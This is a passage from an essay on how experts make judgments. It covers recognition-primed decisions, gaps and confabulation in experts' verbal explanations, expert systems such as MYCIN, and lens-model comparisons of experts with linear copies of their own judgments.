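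Decision makers compared options in 38% of decisions within their own job on the fire and in 61% of decisions about managing staff or dealing with other parts of the organization. Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, since these men had spent longer learning about fire than about organizations. Expertise may be the reason, but organizational decisions also have to satisfy several people at once. Klein expects even experienced people to compare options when they must justify a choice or resolve a conflict.

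The time available also changes how a person decides. The crew leader at the creek ordered his people down the hill as soon as reports of smoke came in. Once they were safe, he spent several minutes comparing two routes back to camp, one along the creek and the other up a steep ridge.

Klein says the model accounts for 50% to 95% of experienced people's decisions across studies of firefighters, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and military planners. This range is too wide for an average to mean much.

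### The interviews behind the numbers

Most of this evidence comes from the critical decision method, which Klein's group developed from an older technique for studying critical incidents. The interviewer asks the person to describe a demanding incident from start to finish, without interrupting. The interviewer then goes back over the story to build a timeline and asks what the person saw, expected, wanted and considered at each decision point. In the first study, the interviews took about two hours, and coding each incident took another three to seven hours.

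Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that the method produces an inventory of critical cues, an account of how the expert's view of the situation developed, and a classification of the decisions. They recommend it for training and for designing decision aids. They also argue that a list of separate skills can't explain expertise, just as vocabulary and syntax can't explain fluency in a language. If so, their inventory of cues can't be a complete record of what the expert knows, though a trainee may still find it very useful.

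The main difficulty is that the researchers make claims about thinking that people can't report, using what people report afterwards as evidence. A commander who says he considered only one option may have forgotten the others. Or he may be right that he was aware of only one, but unable to tell whether his brain had ruled out others before he became aware of them. The method can show that a decision didn't feel like a comparison, but not how the recognition worked.

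As a precaution, Klein and colleagues looked first for rules, calculations and deliberation, and turned to other descriptions only when they found none. They also asked commanders to recreate what they had seen and heard instead of asking why they had acted. The commanders insisted that they hadn't considered alternatives even when the questions invited them to say they had, so they probably weren't trying to please the interviewers. But the researchers did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way, and they say they do not offer their data as firm evidence for the model.

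The wildland study improved on some of this. Two coders independently coded 18 decision points and agreed on 94% of the codes for choosing an action and 89% of the judgments about whether the person had recognized the situation. Researchers spent eight days at the fire but managed to question people at the moment of decision only five times. They collected 60 of the 110 decision points in interviews three or five months later. Instant, automatic decisions were somewhat more common in the interviews at the fire than in the later ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that people may remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were.

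These findings don't show whether the decisions were good, since an incompetent commander with 23 years of experience might also recognize situations instantly but misjudge them. The researchers in the first study selected commanders partly by rank and experience, and say they were interested in the process rather than in whether the decisions were correct. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against treating a style of reasoning as the mark of expertise without measuring performance.

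### Chess as a controlled test

Chess avoids several of these problems, because players have ratings based on results and researchers can judge their moves independently. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the board from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost his advantage. He had done better on real positions because he could take in familiar groups of pieces as single units, though his general memory was no better than the beginner's. Later studies found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

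That study had three participants and tested how well they remembered positions, not how they chose moves. Klein describes a more direct test that he and three colleagues published in 1995. They gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions, asked them to think aloud, and recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had previously awarded points to the playable moves. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) had earned points, but 41 of the players' 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20.

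So the first option to come to mind was usually a reasonable one, as the model predicts. However, most legal moves in chess serve no purpose, and even a casual player would probably do better than picking one at random. More than a third of the first moves also earned no points.

If strong chess players choose moves mainly by recognition, they should still play well when they have little time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual rating when he faced half a dozen grandmasters at once, which left him much less time to calculate. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a large analysis of chess errors in which time pressure made practically no difference until players had less than ten seconds for a move. Errors depended far more on how many of the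 available moves were blunders, which also mattered more than the player's skill.

These results separate recognition from calculation less clearly than they seem to. A grandmaster can calculate a lot in a few seconds, and *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that fast games leave room for calculation and that better players calculate more accurately. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) tested whether strong players rely more on fast processes than weak players do, in which case time pressure should hurt them less. Instead, ratings predicted results less well as games got faster, so slow thinking seems to matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

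In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) compared the moves players first favored with the moves they chose after more thought, using tactical problems that had a clear best move. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on easy and hard problems alike. Because the players who deliberated had started from an intuitive move, the study shows the value of adding deliberation to intuition. It doesn't show that deliberation can replace intuition, although eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) took it to suggest that people are better off thinking than relying on intuition.

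How well recognition works also depends on the type of problem. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) asked players for a quick choice, then other candidate moves, and finally their best choice. Less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Tactics often depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a player relying on a general sense of the position may miss the one reply that refutes a move.

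These findings can fit Klein's model, because the model includes mental simulation, which is a kind of looking ahead. But they are evidence against the stronger view that an expert's first thought is as good as anything they could reach by thinking longer. A commander at a growing fire may have to act on his first thought anyway, because the fire gets worse while he looks for a better one.

### Why recognition is not the same as tacit judgment

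Experienced commanders working under severe time pressure on the kind of problem they know best probably make around four-fifths of their difficult decisions by recognition. When they have more time and more people to satisfy, the share may be closer to half. These figures estimate how often people decide without comparing options, and are much weaker evidence of how often they decide for reasons they can't state.

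The decision to turn away the tanker counts as recognition in the wildland study, yet the man who made it could explain every step of his reasoning. So could the commander who chose not to hose a fire through the back window. Another commander found flames climbing a laundry chute and sent a hose to the floor above. He could state the rule he followed, which was to attack a fire from above when the building channels it upwards. All these decisions belong to the same category as the lieutenant's order to leave the house.

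A decision can also involve explicit comparison and still depend on tacit judgment. One commander in the first study was finishing work at a fire when another call came in, and he deliberated about whether his crew was fresh enough to go. The researchers counted this as a comparison. But he had to judge how tired his men were, and he may have done so from their faces and movements without being able to explain how. Taynor and colleagues found some recognition in 41 of the 54 wildland decisions that involved weighing alternatives.

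The share of decisions an expert can explain doesn't measure how much of their competence can be put into words, because some decisions matter more than others. A fire commander might be able to explain nine decisions out of ten, but his crew's lives might depend on the tenth. A single decision is also often partly explicit and partly tacit. Klein and colleagues cite the rule that firefighters should leave a building if the roof is about to collapse. Anyone can learn the rule in a few seconds, but it is useless to someone who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse.

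## What experts' explanations leave out and get wrong

The rule about collapsing roofs leaves out the hard part, and omission is probably the most common fault in experts' explanations. An expert can also sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and describing a judgment can make the judgment itself worse. Anyone who collects written reasoning has to deal with all three problems, and they don't have the same remedy.

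### Steps that surgeons leave out

Surgeons teach operations largely by talking trainees through them, so researchers can compare what surgeons say with what the operation requires. Researchers identify the required steps and decisions using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview and observation methods that includes Klein's critical decision method.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior trainee. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and could add anything missing. Finally, an interviewer went through the recording with each surgeon and asked about the thinking behind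 it. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (the paper also gives the number of decisions as 14), then scored the filmed teaching against that list.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The middle column counts a step only if the surgeon explained how to do it. Even the surgeon who taught most thoroughly left out half of these explanations and more than half of the decisions.

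The list came from the same three surgeons, because the researchers could find no agreed list of the steps in a colonoscopy. Every omission was therefore a step that at least one of them could describe when asked. Steps that none of them could put into words would not be on the list, so these figures don't measure how much of the skill is tacit. Some omissions may also be harmless, such as getting the patient's consent, which a teacher might reasonably skip. But the list also includes judging how hard one can push without causing harm, and a surgeon could describe that decision correctly and still leave the trainee with no idea what "too hard" feels like.

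*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) had a more independent list of actions and decisions, because three surgeons who had not done the teaching helped supply it. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, which opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions, though the second figure is rough because there were so few decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

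In their interviews, the same teachers covered 20 of the 46 items on the full list without prompting and 31 when a trained interviewer prompted them, which still left 15 missing. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found similar gaps when trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons working from memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Others, who had instruments and visual aids in front of them, described the steps more completely.

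Sullivan and colleagues attribute these omissions to automation. With years of practice, the steps of a procedure blend together and surgeons perform them without attention, so they can no longer report them. That may be why surgeons leave out decisions more often than actions, but a simpler possibility is that they can see their hands moving, which reminds them to mention what they are doing. If they check whether the patient is tolerating the procedure and find no problem, nothing happens that would remind them to mention the check.

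Many of the steps experts leave out are worth recovering. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which learners whose instruction was based on cognitive task analysis did better by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. Evidently, much of what the experts had left unsaid could be put into words.

### Reasons that people make up

A careful reader might notice a missing step in an expert's explanation, but a false reason is harder to spot because it leaves no gap. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain their own behavior, they usually work out what would plausibly make someone act that way and report that, rather than recalling what went on in their heads.

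In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice, often with a worried glance that suggested they doubted the interviewer's sanity.

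Nisbett and Wilson also cited an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

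In the most informative of these experiments, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced them. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations.

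| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers apparently knew no more about their own reasons than strangers did. Both groups were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that credentials count. These correlations compare group averages over only five facts, so they are imprecise and are weak evidence about any one reader. But if the pattern applies to experts, their explanations would be most accurate where the textbook already gives the right reason, and least accurate where they know something that the textbook doesn't. Michael Riley's mistaken report that the Iraqi missile had accelerated fits this pattern, since acceleration is a plausible sign of a missile.

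Nisbett and Wilson summed up their view by reversing Polanyi's remark: "we sometimes tell more than we can know." They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the studies didn't show people could *never* report such influences accurately. Some of their questions were also unfair. A woman who sees the stockings in one order can't observe the effect of position, which appears only when someone compares many people's choices.

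Because these experiments compared groups, they couldn't identify which individuals had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment that could, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

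People caught only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when those they mentioned in an interview afterwards are included. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others cited something true of the face they had originally picked, so the explanations were not all inventions. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought had been universally cited but never followed up.

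The word "blindness" now looks too strong. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computerized versions of the task and afterwards asked people to pick out the pairs where the computer had shown them the wrong picture. They estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap. The evidence is much stronger for color photographs of varied scenes than for faces like those in the original study. People later identified 83% of the unreported swaps with scenes and 29% with faces. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported only about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half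 when asked later.

This is a serious objection to the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it doesn't make their explanations any more truthful. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen. They gave a fluent, false explanation because somebody had asked them to explain their choice. Professionals who have to justify a decision on a form or to a committee are presumably more tempted to invent reasons.

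### When people do know their reasons

People can describe how they make choices far more accurately than the stocking study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was at least 0.80 in both studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for movies.

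The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned money for inferring the weights accurately. The choosers did better than the observers, so they seem to have known something about their own thinking that the observers could not work out from the choices. This contradicts the result with the job applicant.

However, the task made self-knowledge unusually easy. The attributes were already described in words, and people saw the same nine attributes 100 times in a row. An officer entering a burning house has no such list, and his explanation can be wrong because he never singled out the cue that influenced him.

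K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had proposed in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on this kind of difference. They accepted that many explanations are unreliable, but thought that Nisbett and Wilson had condemned verbal reports in general on the evidence of bad ones. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of psychologists' polarized positions on introspection, though the two sides are closer than that makes them sound. In Ericsson and Simon's account, people can report what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They can't report what they never attended to, and if someone asks about it they have to guess. From this they derived conditions for a trustworthy report:

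- The person speaks during the task, or immediately after a task that lasted only a few seconds.
- The person says whatever comes to mind and does not explain or justify it to the listener.
- The thoughts are already in words, or go into words easily.

Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head meets the conditions if she mutters "four sixes, 24, carry the two." If she stops to explain why she carries the two, she has to produce thoughts she wouldn't otherwise have had, and the record no longer shows how she normally multiplies.

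Later evidence largely supports this distinction. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, although it could slow them down. Explaining improved performance on average. Ericsson was assessing his own method, but it is hard to see how that would account for the difference between the two kinds of speech.

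A test of whether speaking changes a performance doesn't show that the speech is complete, and Ericsson and Simon never claimed it was. Klein's chess players were thinking aloud when they named the first moves that occurred to them. Their reports are good evidence of which moves they considered, but don't explain why those moves occurred to them first. The colonoscopy teachers were also told to think aloud, but they were talking for a trainee's benefit, so most of what they said was probably explanation. Most writing by experts is also explanation. Case reports, textbooks and incident reviews address a reader, and experts usually write them long after the decision.

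### Descriptions that spoil the judgment

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that putting a face into words makes people worse at recognizing it, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Their participants watched a short film of a bank robbery and then did something unrelated for 20 minutes. Half of them then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did another unrelated task. When they all tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64% of those who had not.

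Later studies often found a smaller effect or none, so dozens of laboratories agreed on a procedure in advance, repeated the experiment, and published the combined results in 2014 as a registered replication report. When people described the robber after a delay of 20 minutes, as in the original experiment, describing him lowered the rate of correct identification by 16 percentage points. When they described him straight after the film and saw the photographs 20 minutes later, it lowered the rate by only 4 points. The effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing. The robber was also in every lineup, so the experiment can't distinguish worse memory from greater reluctance to pick someone.

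For experts, the average effect of describing a perception matters less than which people it harms. Joseph Melcher and Schooler (1996) had people taste a wine, then either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from others. Describing the wine made regular drinkers with no wine training worse at recognizing it, but it did not hurt trained tasters or people who rarely drank wine. Melcher and Schooler argue that description does damage when someone's perception is more developed than their vocabulary. They found the same pattern in 2004 with people they had taught to identify mushrooms. Describing a mushroom harmed those who had learned from examples but not those who had learned the concepts. A trained taster would therefore be fairly safe, because his profession has given him words for what he tastes, whereas Klein's lieutenant had no such vocabulary for what was wrong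 with the room.

Giving reasons can also change a preference. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. These students seem to have chosen reasons that were easy to state and then adjusted their ratings to match. In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson found that describing a movement can also impair it. Skilled golfers who had spent five minutes describing their putting needed about twice as many attempts to regain their earlier standard as skilled golfers who had done something else. Describing their putting did not make less skilled golfers perform worse.

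These experiments were short, several were small, and none involved a professional making a decision with serious consequences. They also have to be weighed against the 94 pooled studies, in which explaining usually helped. Whether explaining helps probably depends on the task. People can get better at a logic puzzle by putting its steps into words, but they may get worse at recognizing a face or hitting a putt, because describing it directs their attention to the parts that have names.

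### Building competence out of stated rules

From the 1960s to the 1980s, computer scientists tried to build programs that performed like experts, working directly from what experts could say. These programs, called expert systems, contained many rules, each giving the conclusion to draw under certain conditions, and a procedure for chaining the rules together. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down the rules, ran them on cases and took the mistakes back to the expert.

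Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford helped found the field with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He believed that a program's performance depended mainly on how much knowledge it contained and only slightly on how clever its reasoning methods were. These programs were therefore limited by their knowledge, which engineers had to extract from busy experts one rule at a time. He called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

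Part of the difficulty was that experts left exceptions out of their rules. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe how an expert would agree with one of his own rules, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't quite true. Each exception needed another rule, which had exceptions of its own.

Some systems still worked well. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, eight outside specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use, partly because typing in each case took doctors so long.

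John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts. The program checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. It started in 1980 with several hundred rules and grew to many thousands. The company eventually estimated that XCON and related systems saved it about $40 million a year, though its engineers had to keep rewriting the rules as the products changed.

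These successes all came on narrow problems, and much of the relevant knowledge was already in manuals or textbooks. Mistakes were also fairly easy to identify, so the engineers could find a missing rule by watching the program fail, without relying on the expert to remember it. Most importantly, people had already done any perceiving the task required. One of MYCIN's rules drew a conclusion about the type of bacterium from where the doctor *suspected* it had entered the body. That suspicion may have been a tacit judgment, but the program needed only the result. XCON worked from a list of parts whose dimensions and power requirements were already known.

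The rules also depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules often left out the reasons students needed. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age check had no medical purpose and only stopped the program from asking whether a small child drank. The rule worked in the program, but a student who took the age check as medical knowledge would have learned something false.

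Broader problems were harder for programs built on experts' knowledge. INTERNIST-1 covered most of internal medicine and drew heavily on the knowledge of one eminent physician, Jack Myers of the University of Pittsburgh. In 1982 its developers tested it on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for publication found 35.

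The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that such programs would never reach real expertise. They thought that an expert who has to state rules falls back on those he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. MYCIN's results count against this as a general claim, at least for problems that are already in words when they reach the program. INTERNIST-1's results fit the claim better but don't confirm it, because that program also had technical weaknesses, such as its poor handling of how a disease develops over time.

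### What more text can cure

More text corrects omissions better than it corrects the other faults in experts' explanations. The colonoscopy teachers missed 57%, 75% and 62% of the decisions. If each had missed decisions independently of the others, their pooled explanations would have missed only 0.57 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 27%. If they had tended to miss the same ones, the pooled explanations could have missed as much as 57%. The published percentages don't show which case is closer. A large archive by many writers should fill in whatever individuals forget at random, but it may still lack the decisions that every expert makes automatically. It will also lack any *unrecorded cue*, which is a cue that the expert perceived but that is absent from the data. For example, a thousand incident reports with only the words "did not feel right" contain no more information about the heat of the room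 than one such report.

Reading more explanations can make invented reasons harder to detect. In the job-applicant experiment, people made up the same wrong reasons as strangers did, because they all shared the same ideas about what influences a judgment. If experts in a profession share a mistaken theory of their own skill, their explanations will agree, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Detail and confidence don't help the reader either, since people explained choices they had never made as fully and confidently as their real ones. An imitator trained on such explanations would learn which reasons experts consider respectable. Checking whether those are the real reasons requires evidence from outside the explanations, like the radar tape that contradicted Riley.

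Whether explaining a judgment interferes with it depends on when people explain it. Asking experts for reasons before they decide might change the decision, as it did with the jams, and the archive then contains a worse judgment with a tidy explanation. Asking afterwards leaves the decision unchanged but gives experts time to forget their real reasons and think of better-sounding ones. Recording people as they think aloud avoids much of both problems and is probably the best way to collect reasoning where the work allows it, though it captures only what they are attending to.

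## Measuring the part of a judgment that stated rules miss

Researchers can also study a judgment without asking the expert to explain it. They record what the expert decided in many cases, which cues were available, and how each case turned out. They can then work out how much of the expert's accuracy a simple formula based on the recorded cues would reproduce. The remaining accuracy is not the same as the tacit part of the judgment.

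The usual tool is the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He pictured cues as a lens between a person and a fact that the person can't observe directly. A doctor can't see whether a patient will need surgery tomorrow, but she can measure his pulse and blood pressure. Her judgment and the outcome both depend on such cues, so the more closely her use of them matches their relationship to the outcome, the more accurate she will be.

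### The lens model equation

Suppose there are $k$ recorded cues, $X_1$ to $X_k$. Researchers fit two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the expert's judgment $Y_s$ and the other predicts the outcome $Y_e$:

$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{s,j}X_j + e_s, \qquad Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{e,j}X_j + e_e.$$

The residuals $e_s$ and $e_e$ are whatever the formulas fail to predict. Because of how the fitting works, neither residual correlates with the cues. The correlation between judgments and outcomes therefore splits into one part that runs through the two formulas and another that runs through the two residuals. Ledyard Tucker published the result in this form in 1964:

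$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how closely the best linear formula over the recorded cues tracks it.
- $R_s$ is the expert's consistency, meaning how closely a linear formula tracks the expert's own judgments. It falls if the expert judges the same case differently on different days, but also if the expert follows a steady rule that isn't linear.
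- $G$ is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is high if the expert gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive if cases that the expert rates higher than her formula would also tend to turn out higher than the recorded cues predict.

$C$ therefore measures valid judgment that a linear rule over the recorded cues doesn't capture. For example, suppose $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are all 0.8. The linear part of the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Both square roots equal 0.6, so the other part is 0.36 × $C$. If $C$ is 0.1, the expert's accuracy is 0.512 + 0.036 = 0.548.

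Now replace the expert with the formula that predicts *her own* judgments. This formula has learned nothing from the outcomes and only imitates her. But it is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is $G R_e$ = 0.64. The crude copy predicts better than the original. The expert does better than her copy only if

$$C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} > G\,R_e\,(1-R_s),$$

which in this example requires $C$ to exceed about 0.36.

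The copy does better because it removes inconsistency. An admissions officer might give the same file a 7 on Monday morning and a 5 on Friday afternoon, for reasons unrelated to the applicant. A formula fitted to hundreds of her grades averages out these swings and keeps the weights she typically gives to test scores and references. It also leaves out anything she perceives that it can't represent. The formula is more accurate than she is when her inconsistency reduces her accuracy more than those perceptions improve it.

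### Models that predict better than the people they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. They judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Each patient's existing diagnosis counted as the correct answer. Psychologists commonly believed that the pattern of the scores distinguished the two groups, so adding the scores up would be a very poor substitute for looking at the whole profile.

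Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's judgments, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they copied when tested on the same cases. When he instead fitted them to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

He also averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists and fitted a formula to the average.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
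|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the linear copy | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Consistency ($R_s$) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the copy had little left to correct and did slightly worse than the original. $C$ also rose, because inconsistency lowers it. Suppose a quarter of the variance in an expert's residual comes from a real insight that correlates 0.4 with the outcome's residual, and the rest is noise. Then $C$ is only √0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. An expert with a small $C$ may therefore have a fairly good insight but apply it erratically.

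$C$ also varied a lot between groups of patients. In one group of 181, it averaged 0.19, and the typical psychologist was more accurate (0.20) than the copy (0.13). In the smallest group, of 42, it averaged −0.16, so whatever the psychologists added to a weighted sum made them less accurate. The same psychologists judged the same kinds of scores in both groups, so $C$ can't be a fixed property of an expert.

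Other researchers found the same advantage for linear copies. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which psychology students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and every psychology student's copy was more accurate than the student. Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms had gone bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their copies 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their copies. But some of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few firms far from the rest. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the copies did better than the officers they were based on.

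Goldberg used the same judgments by the officers and the same outcomes for the firms, so some of what had looked like judgment that no formula could capture was apparently a curved relationship that a straight line fitted badly. How much of the officers' judgment is left unexplained always depends on which formula the researchers use.

A copy's success also doesn't show that the expert thinks in weighted sums. In an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, people learned to judge objects by size, shape and color under a rule that combined the cues nonlinearly. After long practice, one person reached an accuracy of 0.84, and a linear copy of that person reached 0.89. A weighted sum does well whenever increasing each cue generally moves the correct judgment in a consistent direction, even if the exact relationship isn't linear. Dawes found that formulas with random weights did about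 as well as copies of the judges, provided that each weight had the right sign. So the copies' accuracy depends little on the particular weights they took from the experts.

### How large C turns out to be

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, $G$ was 0.81, $R_e$ was 0.79 and $R_s$ was 0.80, so the worked example is close to a typical case. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for their linear copies. The average $C$ was only 0.05, and the median was zero. These figures come from a working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

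| | Tasks | $C$ | Judges' accuracy | Copies' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| People with some training | 29 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | 211 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Judges worked out the cues themselves | 40 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

We can learn little about experts from the overall average, because most of the tasks were laboratory experiments with novices. Many papers didn't report $C$, and for those papers Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They considered this reasonable because of how experimenters had generated the data. If an experimenter creates outcomes by adding random numbers to a weighted sum of the cues, the outcome's residual is pure chance, and no skill could predict it.

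For experts, $C$ was several times larger, and they were almost as accurate as their copies. With the experts' average values in the equation, a $C$ of 0.17 adds about 0.06 to their accuracy, and they would need a $C$ of about 0.23 to match the copy. Experts were less accurate than novices, partly because their tasks were less predictable. After allowing for predictability and $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise made people more consistent but not significantly more accurate.

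The pooled averages also have technical problems. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not correct for measurement error or for studies that split a continuous outcome into two categories. These flaws could distort comparisons between kinds of tasks, such as the comparison of experts with novices, which includes only 27 expert tasks.

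### Adding the expert to the model

A competition between an expert and a formula makes a modest $C$ look worthless. But someone who has both can keep the formula and add the expert's residual to it. The residual doesn't correlate with the recorded cues, so it can only help with the part of the outcome that those cues leave unexplained. In the best combination, the share of the variance in outcomes that the two explain together is

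$$R^2 = R_e^2 + C^2(1-R_e^2).$$

In the worked example, where $R_e$ is 0.8, the best formula alone explains 64% of the variance. Adding an expert whose $C$ is 0.1 raises this only to 64.4%. Adding one whose $C$ is 0.36 raises it to almost 69%, so an expert who only ties with her own copy would still be worth consulting.

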